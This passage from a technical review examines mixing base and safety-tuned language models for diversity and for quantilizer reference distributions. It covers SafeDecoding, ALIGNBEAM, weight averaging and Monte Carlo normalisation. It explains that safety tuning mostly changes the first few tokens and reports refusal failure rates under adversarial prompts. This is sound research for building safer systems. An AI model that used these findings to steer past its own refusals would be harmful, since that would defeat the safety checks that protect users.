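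Wang and colleagues also tested a "logit ensemble". They compared all methods by their share of the frontier, meaning the best combinations of diversity and quality that any method achieved. The logit ensemble's share on the simple requests was 0.0%. They describe the ensemble only as merging the two models' next-token distributions, so it is unclear whether it averaged logits or probabilities. Their appendix on the experimental set-up gives no mixing weights. They also report no area for the ensemble, which suggests that they didn't vary the weights. The result is therefore weak evidence against logit mixing, since a different λ might have done much better.

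A more informative baseline is the rule that picks the base model at random with a fixed probability. This would be exactly the arithmetic mixture if the program chose a model at every token, but it switches models only at word boundaries. On the simple requests, the random rule had an area of 0.451, compared with 0.474 for the best rule, and did better than the other four rules based on uncertainty or type of word. Wang and colleagues point out that much of its variety is in wording, and that it contributed nothing to the frontier for one important measure of variety in meaning. But even when they counted only measures of meaning, its area was 0.409, against 0.452 for the best rule. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including the base model at all, perhaps helped by the rules about first tokens and endings. The base model does seem essential, because combining two different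 tuned models gave an area of only 0.014.

### Human ratings and unfinished answers

Four students with a background in computer science compared three answers from base–aligned collaboration with three from the tuned model on each of 40 requests, 20 from a dataset of simple requests and 20 from a dataset of real conversations. On the simple requests, they rated the collaboration's quality at 4.04 out of 5 and the tuned model's at 2.83, and they found the collaboration's answers more varied in 79.0% of comparisons. On the real conversations, the ratings were 3.83 and 3.44, and they found the collaboration's answers more varied in 63.9% of comparisons.

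The tuned model looks surprisingly bad here because Wang and colleagues adjusted both methods to get nearly equal scores from the reward model, which meant raising the tuned model's temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. In their published example, at a temperature of 1.45, two of the tuned model's three emails inviting a partner to Corfu ended in gibberish. The ratings show that adding a base model is a better way to increase variety than raising the temperature this far, but not that people prefer the collaboration to an ordinary tuned model. They also cast doubt on the reward model, because people saw a clear difference in quality between two methods it scored about equally.

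Setting the threshold to favour the base model also makes answers more likely to stop too early. In one set of ten jokes, an answer was only "Here's one for ya," because the program switched models after those words and the other model then ended the text. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting such answers by their length and trying again.

Discarding answers that stop early and sampling again would distort a reference distribution only slightly, as long as early stopping is fairly rare. If one answer in ten is discarded, each remaining answer becomes about 1.11 times as likely, because its probability is divided by 0.9. The minimum length would have to allow for requests that have good short answers.

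### Whether the lost variety was useful

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that tuning removes little of value. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version on controversial questions and on requests for advice or suggestions. The chat model's answers were more alike. On the controversial questions, two of its answers shared 36% of their distinct words on average, against 17% for the base model. But its answers were also more than ten times as long, so each could include points that the base model spread over several answers.

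To test this, Lake and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a chat answer covered everything in each of five base-model answers, and how helpful each base-model answer was. Base-model answers that contained something the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful. On controversial questions, the base model tended to answer either yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides. They conclude that quality control and combining several answers into one explain most of the apparent loss of variety.

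This fits the exercises and anecdotes that the base model produced when asked for a reputed job. It fits the tuned model's own answers less well, since a person who wants one suggestion doesn't benefit from a longer explanation of why data science is prestigious. The study also can't rule out the loss of rare good answers. An idea that a base model produces once in 1,000 draws has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in five draws. Lake and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes rare answers even less likely to appear.

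Their second experiment suggests an alternative to mixing. With a prompt containing three example answers, the base model's helpfulness on the controversial questions rose from 2.21 to 4.00 out of 5, compared with 4.78 for the chat model. Its answers remained more varied than the chat model's, sharing 23% of their distinct words. A prompted base model therefore also falls between the unprompted base model and the chat model, and it is a single model with ordinary token probabilities. Anyone proposing a mixture as a reference should probably compare it with this simpler option.

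### Diversity and coverage

Diversity and coverage can move in opposite directions. A model that gave ten equally common and equally mediocre answers to a research question would be far more diverse than one that gave the same mediocre answer 99% of the time and a brilliant one the other 1%. But only the second model covers the brilliant answer, and 300 draws from it would include that answer about 95% of the time. Comparing average quality as well doesn't help much, because an average is a poor measure of the best 1% of answers.

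Which model has better coverage also depends on what counts as good. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) used questions with many correct answers, such as naming a national park in the United States. A tuned model that always names Yellowstone has perfect coverage if any correct answer will do, but may have almost none if the utility function favours a lesser-known park.

Selective layer restoration mixes weights instead of outputs, by resetting a continuous block of a tuned model's layers to their values in the base model. To choose the block, the researchers prompted the model for random digits or letters within a given range. They picked the block that gave the most even spread of valid choices while keeping the probability of a valid choice at 90% or more of the tuned model's. They measured coverage by counting the different correct answers in 128 draws, which is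 a better guide than counting all distinct answers.

Across three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, this increased the number of distinct correct answers by 169.5% on average, while the share of answers that were correct fell by only 1.8%. In creative writing, diversity rose by 42.5% and quality fell by 2.1%. Averaging all the weights of the two models did worse, raising diversity by 27.3% and lowering quality by 6.0%. The placement of the base model's weights therefore seems to matter, as well as their proportion.

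Zhang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of up to 64 attempts solved a school mathematics problem, which is the success rate of Best-of-N with a perfect checker. The restored models did better at every number of attempts. However, the test used only problems that the tuned model had got wrong when always choosing its most probable token. This selection puts the tuned model at a disadvantage, because a different model of equal ability would probably solve some of those problems and fail some of the excluded ones.

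A restored model is practical for a quantilizer because it is one ordinary network, so it takes no more compute to run than the tuned model and gives an exact probability for each answer. But it has no continuous λ, and resetting a block of layers could remove learned caution along with repetitiveness.

### What is known about harm

None of the studies of conformative decoding, base–aligned collaboration, lost variety or layer restoration measured harm. Peeperkorn and colleagues removed offensive prompts from their dataset before testing. Wang and colleagues warn that more diversity might amplify harmful output, and recommend using content filters with their method and avoiding it in safety-critical applications.

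Fei and colleagues did test safety, using GPT-4o to rate answers to safety-critical prompts. Nudging made the base models much safer, with ratings comparable to those of tuned models. But, as in the ToxiGen test of proxy-tuning, the rated answers were the most probable ones, not random samples. The result also may not hold for base–aligned collaboration, because its uncertainty rule gives the base model control at the points where nudging takes it away.

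## SafeDecoding and the first tokens: how harm changes along the scale

A designer who wants a mixture that is safer than the base model and broader than the tuned one can choose λ more easily if harm falls gradually as λ rises. But safety tuning mostly changes the first tokens of an answer, where a model either refuses or starts to comply.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their tuned versions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They ran each base model and its tuned version over the same 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer that another model had written, and computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position in the answer. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, which means that once a harmful answer is under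 way, the tuned model predicts the next token much as the base model does.

### Why the opening matters

Base models tend to continue whatever they have started. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama base models 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probability the models gave the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose, where many different words could come next.

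This may also explain why tuning changes later tokens so little. Training on a refusal adjusts a model most where its predictions were poor, and the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well. The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes that later tokens are almost certain, so a probability of 0.5 only loosely supports it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues instead that early positions receive stronger training signals because early tokens influence every later prediction.

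If the opening settles the rest, the harm of a mixture depends mainly on one choice. Suppose an answer to a harmful request can open only with refusal or with compliance. The base model complies 95% of the time and the tuned model 0.01%. In a geometric mixture, the log-odds of compliance are a weighted average of the two models' log-odds:

log-odds(λ) = (1−λ)·log-odds(base) + λ·log-odds(tuned)

| λ | Compliance, geometric mixture | Compliance, arithmetic mixture |
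|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 47.6% | 71.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 47.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.21% | 23.8% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The arithmetic mixture's compliance rate falls linearly as λ increases. The geometric mixture's rate follows an S-shaped curve that would look almost flat beyond λ = 0.5 on a chart with a linear vertical axis, but it still falls by a factor of about 400 between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, that drop lowers the upper bound on the chance of a harmful answer from over 100%, which is useless, to 1%.

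Compliance drops at a different λ for each prompt. It passes 50% at λ = 0.24 in this example, but would pass it at λ = 0.5 if the tuned model complied 5% of the time. The average curve over many prompts is therefore smoother than the curve for a single prompt, and it can hide prompts on which the mixture is still nearly as harmful as the base model.

A designer could estimate part of this curve without generating any text. *GradShield* (2026), a paper on preserving safety during fine-tuning, uses the gap between the first-token logits of "I", as in "I cannot", and "Sure". When further training eroded a model's safety, this gap began to shrink as harmful compliance began to rise. In a logit mixture, the gap is exactly the weighted average of the two models' gaps, so running each model once on a prompt gives the gap for every λ. This estimate would miss harmful answers that open in some other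 way.

With more than two possible openings, the curve needn't fall steadily. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a related technique that adds a vector to a network's internal activity. Its theory predicts that the promoted behaviour becomes more likely along an S-shaped curve, while some individual tokens become more likely at moderate strength and less likely at higher strength. Logit mixtures can produce the same rise and fall, as in the credit-card illustration, where a disclaimer followed by a general overview appeared at λ = 1/6.

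An intermediate λ also may not produce intermediate answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a logit mixture can't recover a kind of response that both models make very unlikely, provided the normaliser isn't too small. If the base model nearly always complies and the tuned model nearly always refuses, a careful partial answer may be rare at every λ. The condition matters because a tiny normaliser made the harmful answer so common in the earlier example of web-page text.

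### How SafeDecoding works

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) mix the original model with an "expert" only at the start of an answer. The expert is the original model after a small amount of extra tuning on its own refusals. To collect these refusals, they gave the original model 36 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to select the answers that effectively refused.

For each of the first m tokens, the program does the following:

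1. It ranks the tokens by probability under each model and takes the top k from both lists, choosing the smallest k for which the lists share at least c tokens. Only the shared tokens remain available.
2. It gives each of these tokens the weight p_original + α·(p_expert − p_original).
3. It normalises the weights and chooses a token.

After m tokens, the original model writes the rest alone. The main experiments used m = 2, c = 5 and α = 3.

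The formula in step 2 is an arithmetic mixture with λ = α, so α = 3 extrapolates well past the expert. Suppose the original model opens with "Sure" 80% of the time, "I" 10%, "Sorry" 5% and "Here" 5%, while the expert gives these tokens 5%, 70%, 20% and 5%. The weights are then −145%, 190%, 50% and 5%. A sampler has to treat the negative weight as zero, and normalising the others gives "I" 77.6%, "Sorry" 20.4% and "Here" 2.0%. This removes "Sure". "Here" could also open a harmful answer, but it remains because both models give it 5%. On harmless requests the two models should give mostly similar probabilities, so the mixture should stay close to the original model.

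The table shows results for Vicuna, a chat model with weak safety tuning, and for the chat version of Llama-2. The second row shows the average result over six sets of prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

| | Vicuna alone | Vicuna with SafeDecoding | Llama-2 alone | Llama-2 with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to refuse, direct harmful requests | 17% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
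| Failures to refuse, adversarial prompts | 83% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.70 | 6.63 | 6.38 | 6.07 |
| Helpfulness on Just-Eval (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.07 | 4.15 | 3.93 |

Two tokens were thus enough to change most answers, with a small loss of helpfulness. But MT-Bench and Just-Eval are poor tests of over-refusal because they consist largely of ordinary requests, and over-refusal mainly affects harmless requests that look dangerous.

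The failure rates count any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as a success. But Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 250 responses first refused and then complied, so the opening doesn't always determine the rest of the response. They also had GPT-4 rate harm from 1 to 5. Vicuna with SafeDecoding averaged between 1.00 and 1.44 on every set of prompts, which suggests that such reversals were uncommon in its responses.

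In further tests on Vicuna, harm fell as α and m increased, then levelled off from about α = 3 and m = 2. The main results came from always choosing the most probable token after the mixed opening. When the researchers sampled from a wider set of tokens instead, failures increased, because sampling sometimes picked a harmful token that the mixture had made less likely but not ruled out. Using the mixture as a reference distribution requires sampling, so the failure rates in the table are probably too low for that use.

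SafeDecoding did less well in a later comparison. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) used the same settings to combine a model tuned for helpfulness with models tuned for safety. SafeDecoding preserved helpfulness but made answers involving adult content only slightly safer.

The restriction to shared tokens may limit SafeDecoding. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) points out that it discards a refusal token to which the original model assigns a low probability, however high the expert's probability for it. The newer method therefore switches between the tokens that both models rank highly and those that either does, depending on how well the two models have agreed so far. The wider set is also better for a reference distribution because it gives fewer openings a probability of zero.

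### Refusals at several mixing weights

No published work seems to measure harm across the whole range from λ = 0 to 1 for a logit mixture of a base model and its own tuned version. Proxy-tuning's sweep measured truthfulness, and its ToxiGen result used a single strength. The closest substitute is *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which combines the Llama-3.1-8B base model with a small tuned Qwen model, called the anchor. It averages the two models' probabilities for the first six tokens, and the base model generates the rest. It produces three candidate answers this way, and a judge model picks the safest.

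AdvBench and HarmBench contain harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard and XSTest measure over-refusal, so lower is better in the last two columns.

| Weight on the tuned model | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, HarmBench | Over-refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17.5% | 13.8% | 15.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.10 | 41.2% | 28.1% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 81.0% | 59.9% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
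| 0.50 | 94.4% | 80.2% | 20.2% | 24.4% |
| 0.75 | 93.5% | 80.8% | 19.2% | 24.0% |

Refusals rise steeply up to a weight of 0.5 and then stop rising. In the mixed opening, the program extends each candidate with the most probable token, so the text for a given prompt changes abruptly at some weight. The rise in the table is probably smooth because this change happens at different weights for different prompts.

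The flat part can't show whether rare harm continues to fall, because AdvBench's 520 prompts are too few to detect a drop from one harmful answer in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The XSTest figures are also uncertain, because the main experiment gave 40.0% over-refusal at a weight of 0.5, compared with 24.4% here.

It is unclear how much of the rise comes from the anchor's safety tuning. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the anchor with its base version, the system still refused 69.4% of AdvBench requests. They attribute this to the search over candidates, but the system refused only 30.4% when it searched without the mixed steps. Perhaps the anchor's base version already refused many of these requests by itself, as another Qwen base model in the study did (91.9%).

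The number of mixed tokens also mattered. With a weight of 0.85, mixing the first three tokens raised AdvBench refusals to 92.7%, and mixing the first twenty raised them only to 97.3%, which fits the KL measurements. But one mathematics model needed twenty, because with six it would refuse and then give the harmful answer anyway. On longer prompts that disguise the request, mixing six tokens raised Llama's refusals only from 13.3% to 19.7%.

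Increasing the weight can also reduce refusals. *Please refuse to answer me!* tested a version of contrastive decoding that adjusts refusal tokens, and found that refusals of malicious prompts rose and then fell as the scale increased from 3.5 to 5.0. The paper suggests that refusals fell because too strong an adjustment shifts the output towards neutral replies, which aren't refusals but aren't necessarily harmful either.

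### Mixing weights instead of logits

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) covers the whole range between a base and a tuned model by averaging their weights in steps of 0.1. The table shows a safety score based on ToxiGen, where higher is safer, and accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| λ | Gemma-3-12B, safety | Qwen2.5-7B, safety | Gemma-3-12B, IFEval |
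|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 60.3 | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 47.5% |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 55.5% |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 76.2% |
| 1 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 77.1% |

At λ = 0.9, the Gemma mixture follows instructions almost as well as the tuned model but has only about a third of its safety gain, and the Qwen mixture has none. If this is a real property of the models, a designer who set λ by checking usefulness would lose most of the safety gain without noticing. However, the Gemma score is exactly 43.2 at every setting from 0 to 0.3, which suggests a floor in the scoring. The jump at the end of the scale could also come from a difference in how the test treated released and merged models.

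Their second safety test, WMDP, measures hazardous knowledge. Within each family, scores varied by less than five percentage points across the whole range. This is unsurprising because tuning mostly changes what a model will write rather than the knowledge it contains.

Other studies of weights found gentler changes. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which repairs models that lost some safety in fine-tuning, got its best results with only 10% to 40% of the weight on the safety-tuned model. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a "safety basin", a region of weights in which a model stays safe. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that harm fell slowly along the path from a weakly to a strongly safety-tuned model. Both of these models had already had safety training, so the path did not cross an abrupt change from complying to refusing.

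None of these curves can replace one measured on a logit mixture. Hu and colleagues found that IFEval accuracy fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2, whereas logit mixtures at λ = 2 improved several chat models in the tests of decoding-time realignment.

### Safety tuning that reaches further

Some newer training methods spread the effect of safety tuning over more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly tuning suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard direct preference optimization and 9.0 with staged training. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for reasoning models, reports that KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers to safety-related prompts and low on general ones.

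Such tuning would give a mixture another chance to avoid harm after a bad opening, because the tuned model could still redirect the answer. It would also make mixing only the first few tokens less effective. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) writes an assessment before deciding whether to refuse, and its divergence from the untuned version peaks near that decision. If only the first two tokens were mixed, as in SafeDecoding, the untuned model would write most of the assessment and make the decision alone.

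## What probability a mixture gives to a whole answer

A quantilizer needs a reference distribution that gives each complete answer a definite probability. For a logit mixture, that probability depends on where the program normalises. Liu and colleagues, for decoding-time realignment, and Mitchell and colleagues, for emulated fine-tuning, derive formulas that normalise once over all complete answers, but their programs normalise at every token, which produces a different distribution.

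### Two distributions from one formula

The decoding methods sample from the token-by-token mixture. If y_t is the next token and y_<t is the text before it, the mixture gives y_t the probability

p0(y_t | y_<t)^(1−λ) · p1(y_t | y_<t)^λ / Z_t

where Z_t is the sum of the numerator over every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer, including the marker that ends it, gives the answer's exact probability. The program needs all these numbers for sampling anyway, so the calculation costs almost nothing extra. It also works for a text that the mixture didn't write, as long as both models read it.

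The whole-answer mixture gives answer y the probability w(y)/Z, with the weight

w(y) = p0(y)^(1−λ) · p1(y)^λ

The weight is just as easy to compute, but Z is not, because it is the sum of the weights of all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible answers of 50 tokens alone. Z cancels when we divide one answer's probability by another's, so we can know that one answer is exactly three times as likely as another without knowing how likely either is.

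A short calculation connects the two distributions. Along an answer of n tokens, the numerators of the token-by-token formula multiply to w(y), and the denominators multiply to Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n. Therefore

token-by-token probability = w(y) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n)

whole-answer probability = token-by-token probability · (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n) / Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, but the product of the Z_t depends on the path the answer takes.

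For λ between 0 and 1, Z_t is at most 1. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean, so each term in the sum is at most (1−λ)·p0 + λ·p1, and these upper bounds add up to 1. Z_t equals 1 only if the models give the same next-token probabilities, and it is small if they strongly disagree. Token-by-token sampling divides by Z_t at each step so that the probabilities add up to 1, however small Z_t is. It therefore favours paths on which the models disagree, compared with the whole-answer mixture.

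Suppose an answer starts with "a" or "b", and both models give each a probability of 0.5. After "a", both models always write "c". After "b", the base model writes "d" with probability 0.9 and "e" with probability 0.1, while the tuned model does the reverse. At λ = 0.5, Z_2 is 1 after "a" and 0.6 after "b".

| Answer | Base model | Tuned model | Weight | Product of Z_t | Token-by-token | Whole-answer |
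|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| bd | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| be | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The weights sum to Z = 0.8. The whole-answer mixture starts with "a" 62.5% of the time, because neither "bd" nor "be" is likely under both models. The token-by-token mixture starts with "a" only 50% of the time, because it chooses the first token without accounting for the models' disagreement about what follows "b".

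When λ is above 1, the inequality reverses and every Z_t is at least 1. In the same example at λ = 2, Z_2 after "b" is about 8.1. The whole-answer mixture starts with "b" 89% of the time, while the token-by-token mixture still starts with it 50% of the time.

Small differences in Z_t compound over long answers. If Z_t is 0.99 at each of 200 tokens on one path and 0.98 at each token on another, the products differ by a factor of 7.6.

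The arithmetic mixture has a simpler whole-answer version. The weights (1−λ)·p0(y) + λ·p1(y) sum to 1 over all answers, so they need no normaliser. To sample from this version, a program picks one of the two models at random and generates the entire answer with that model. Averaging the probabilities at each token instead gives a different distribution here too, but both densities are easy to compute.

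### How much the difference matters

Chan, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of normalisation in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), using GPT-2 with the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They multiplied the probabilities from the two prompts to find people likely under both. They generated 200 completions and scored each one both ways. Token-by-token normalisation gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan.", because "a" is a likely next word under either prompt even though few of its continuations suit both.

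As a check, they scored the same completions with the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-answer probabilities and 0.090 with the token-by-token probabilities. The difference is probably smaller for a geometric mixture. A plain product gives both models an exponent of 1, so it also sharpens the distribution, shifting probability towards answers that were already likely. In a geometric mixture the exponents add up to 1, so mixing two identical models gives the same distribution back.

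The same question arises when sharpening a single model. Lowering the sampling temperature raises each token's probability to a power α and normalises at every step. Power sampling raises the whole answer's probability to the power α and normalises once. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) shows that power sampling favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, whereas a low temperature favours tokens with many less likely ones.

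In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on accuracy with α = 4. On the MATH500 problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8% with ordinary sampling, 62.8% with a low temperature and 71.5% with an approximation to power sampling. Normalising over whole answers therefore added 8.7 percentage points to the gain from sharpening each token.

Whole-answer sharpening isn't always better, however. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) took a majority vote over several sampled solutions and found that power sampling lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. A wrong answer can win such a vote if a single very probable line of reasoning leads to it, even when several moderately probable lines lead to the correct one. A reference distribution with good coverage needs those moderately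 probable answers, so whole-answer normalisation may not improve coverage.

In other work, the choice between token-by-token and whole-answer calculation made little difference. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) multiplied one model's predictions for an answer, each based on a different line of reasoning. Correcting the token-by-token product towards the whole-answer product changed comments, variable names and equivalent expressions in the generated code, but mostly left the code's behaviour unchanged. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), which restricts a model to the token sequences its tokeniser would produce, also found that a token-by-token approximation worked surprisingly well.

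No published experiment seems to have measured the product of the Z_t for a base model and its own tuned version. The gap may be modest on harmful requests, for two reasons. Z_1 is the same for every answer, so disagreement about the first token alone has no effect, and Qi and colleagues found that the two models' predictions become much more similar after the first few tokens. Creative or open-ended requests could produce a larger gap if the base model keeps producing text that the tuned model would never write.

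### Correcting the samples

Weighting each answer drawn from the token-by-token mixture by its product of the Z_t corrects for the difference between the two mixtures. In the example, half the draws start with "a" and have weight 1, while the other half have weight 0.6. The average weight is 0.8, which is Z, and the draws starting with "a" have 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, of the total weight, as in the whole-answer mixture. With real models, the average weight over a finite sample is an unbiased estimate of Z, and dividing w(y) by it gives an estimate of the whole-answer probability of y.

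For λ between 0 and 1, the product is never above 1, so it can also serve as the probability of keeping a sample. If the program keeps each draw with that probability and discards the rest, the answers it keeps follow the whole-answer mixture exactly. The program can instead run this test at each token, continuing with probability Z_t and otherwise starting again, so it doesn't finish drafts that it would discard.

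The drawback is that each answer kept takes 1/Z drafts on average. If Z_t were 0.99 at every one of 500 tokens, we would keep only about one draft in 150. In the earlier example of web-page text, where the models had little in common, Z at λ = 0.5 is about 0.03, so we would keep about one draft in 33.

Sequential Monte Carlo wastes less work by developing several drafts together. For a geometric mixture it works as follows:

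1. The program starts several empty drafts, called particles, each with a weight of 1.
2. It extends every draft by one token from the token-by-token mixture and multiplies the draft's weight by Z_t.
3. When a few drafts hold most of the weight, it resamples. Heavy drafts get copied, light ones tend to disappear, and all the survivors receive the same average weight.
4. When every draft has ended, it picks one at random in proportion to weight. The average weight is still an unbiased estimate of Z.

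Chan and colleagues prove that, among methods that don't look ahead, sampling from the token-by-token mixture keeps the weights as even as possible at each step. This sampler, which most decoding methods already use, is therefore a good starting point for the correction.

According to Chan and colleagues, Lew and colleagues introduced this way of steering language models in 2023, and in 2024 Zhao and colleagues added trained functions that guide the search towards promising drafts. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), Loula, LeBrun and colleagues combined one language model with constraints such as a programming language's grammar. The weights in their method contain the same product of per-token normalisers. In tests that included Python code, database queries and molecule design, small open models using the method outperformed models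 more than eight times larger. The correction by normalisers was one of three components that improved accuracy.

Chan and colleagues extended the method to several language models. Most of their tests combined a tuned model with itself under two prompts, weighting the prompts equally and using ten particles. The table gives expected accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Better prompt alone | Arithmetic mixture | Geometric mixture |
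|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1% | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| Writing database queries | 36.9% | 39.3% | 41.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.6% | 73.4% | 78.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 58.3% | 49.7% | 54.5% |

The geometric mixture beat the better prompt on three of the four tasks. In theory, the whole-answer arithmetic mixture can't beat the better prompt, because its expected accuracy is the average of the two prompts' accuracies. For database queries, that average is below 37%. The table reports 39.3%, which suggests that the approximation with ten particles is off by a few percentage points.

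The correction itself helped less. When Phi-4 sorted words, the geometric mixture's accuracy was 26.2% with token-by-token sampling and 28.5% with sequential Monte Carlo, and the confidence intervals overlapped slightly. Estimated closeness to the whole-answer mixture stopped improving at roughly 10 to 25 particles. On a task of writing structured data, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per answer. Token-by-token mixing took 1.93 seconds, and sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 seconds with 75.

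Resampling probably matters more for longer answers. Chan and colleagues found that omitting it made almost no difference on three tasks with mostly short outputs. In Azizi and colleagues' mathematics tests, which allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens and used 64 particles, omitting it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Their method took 1.61 times as long as ordinary sampling for Qwen2.5-7B, while an older method that repeatedly revises a single draft took 28.3 times as long for similar accuracy.

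With a finite number of particles, sequential Monte Carlo samples from a third distribution, which lies between the token-by-token and whole-answer mixtures and whose density is hard to compute. The number of samples needed for a good approximation can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution the samples come from. Keeping or discarding complete drafts is slower but avoids this approximation error.

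### When the normaliser is infinite

For λ between 0 and 1, Z is at most 1, so the whole-answer mixture exists whenever the models share at least one possible answer. Above λ = 1, Z can be infinite. Suppose two models can only write "ha" repeatedly. At the start and after each "ha", the base model stops with probability 50% and the tuned model with probability 10%. At λ = 2, an answer's weight is p1(y)²/p0(y), which grows by a factor of 1.62 with each extra "ha". The sum of the weights, Z, is therefore infinite, and the whole-answer mixture doesn't exist.

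The token-by-token mixture still produces finite answers at λ = 2. At each step it stops with probability 0.02/1.64, or about 1.2%, so its answers average 82 tokens, compared with 2 for the base model and 10 for the tuned one. Being able to generate text at λ = 2 therefore doesn't show that the theoretical distribution over whole answers exists.

A length limit makes Z finite because it leaves only finitely many answers. But if texts cut off at the limit count as answers, they receive about 97% of the whole-answer mixture's probability in this example, so the limit would largely determine the distribution.

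Three-model mixtures can have the same problem even at the usual strength of α = 1. If a large base model stops with probability 10% at each step, and the two models above are the small pair, P_large·p1/p0 gives the same weights as the example. With only two models, λ = 1 returns the tuned model and Z is 1. Mitchell and colleagues note that their formula has a normaliser because the two base models differ.

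According to Loula and colleagues, the sum cannot be infinite if the factor multiplying the model's probability has an upper limit. For a three-model mixture, Z is at most C^α if tuning the small model makes no answer more than C times as likely. For a two-model mixture with λ above 1, the corresponding bound is C^(λ−1). An upper limit on the reward also keeps the sum finite if training reached its optimum. In the summary-length experiment in decoding-time realignment, for example, no reward exceeded 0.

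The same effect causes the invalid variances that Manujith and colleagues warn about in diffusion models. If the tuned model's variance is twice the starting model's, the mixture's variance becomes infinite at λ = 2, because the tuned model gives too much probability to values that are very unlikely under the starting model.

### Answers that never end

The token-by-token probabilities of all finite answers add up to 1 only if generation is certain to end. If 5% of runs continued forever, the probabilities would add up to 95%, and the mixture would not be a proper distribution over finite answers.

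For λ between 0 and 1, the probability the mixture gives the end marker is at least the smaller of the two models' probabilities, because their geometric mean is at least that large and dividing by Z_t can only raise it. If both models stop with probability at least 0.1% at every step, so does the mixture, and fewer than one run in 20,000 will exceed 10,000 tokens.

Without such a minimum, a mixture of two models that always finish can sometimes fail to finish. Suppose one model almost never stops after an odd number of tokens and the other almost never stops after an even number. Each model alone still finishes because it can stop at the other lengths, but in the mixture, one of the two makes the end marker unlikely at every length. If the end marker's probability in the mixture falls quickly enough as the text grows, some runs will continue forever.

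Most current networks limit the size of their logits with a normalisation layer, so the end marker keeps some minimum probability at any fixed λ. That minimum may be far too small to matter in practice, so programs set a maximum length. A text that reaches the maximum still has an exact probability, the product of its token probabilities up to that point. Including such texts as outcomes makes the probabilities sum to 1 again. If a program instead discards them and retries, every remaining probability must be divided by the share of runs that finish.

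### Cut-offs and greedy decoding

The weights described above can't restore answers that a cut-off has removed, because they only change how much each drawn answer counts. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) writes the cut-off as a logit of minus infinity, which gives the removed answers probability zero, so the program never draws them.

Applying a cut-off to each model separately can leave no token that both models keep, so Z_t is zero and the formula divides by zero. A cut-off can also prevent an answer from ending. If the models are repeating themselves and give the next repeated word a probability of 95%, a rule that removes tokens below a tenth of the top probability will remove an end marker with a probability of 1%.

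Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives one answer probability 1 and all others 0. The product of the mixture's token probabilities for that answer might be one in a billion, but this is the chance of getting the answer by random sampling and doesn't describe the greedy system. Someone who samples at a temperature other than 1 has to multiply the token probabilities after the temperature adjustment.

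### Models with different vocabularies

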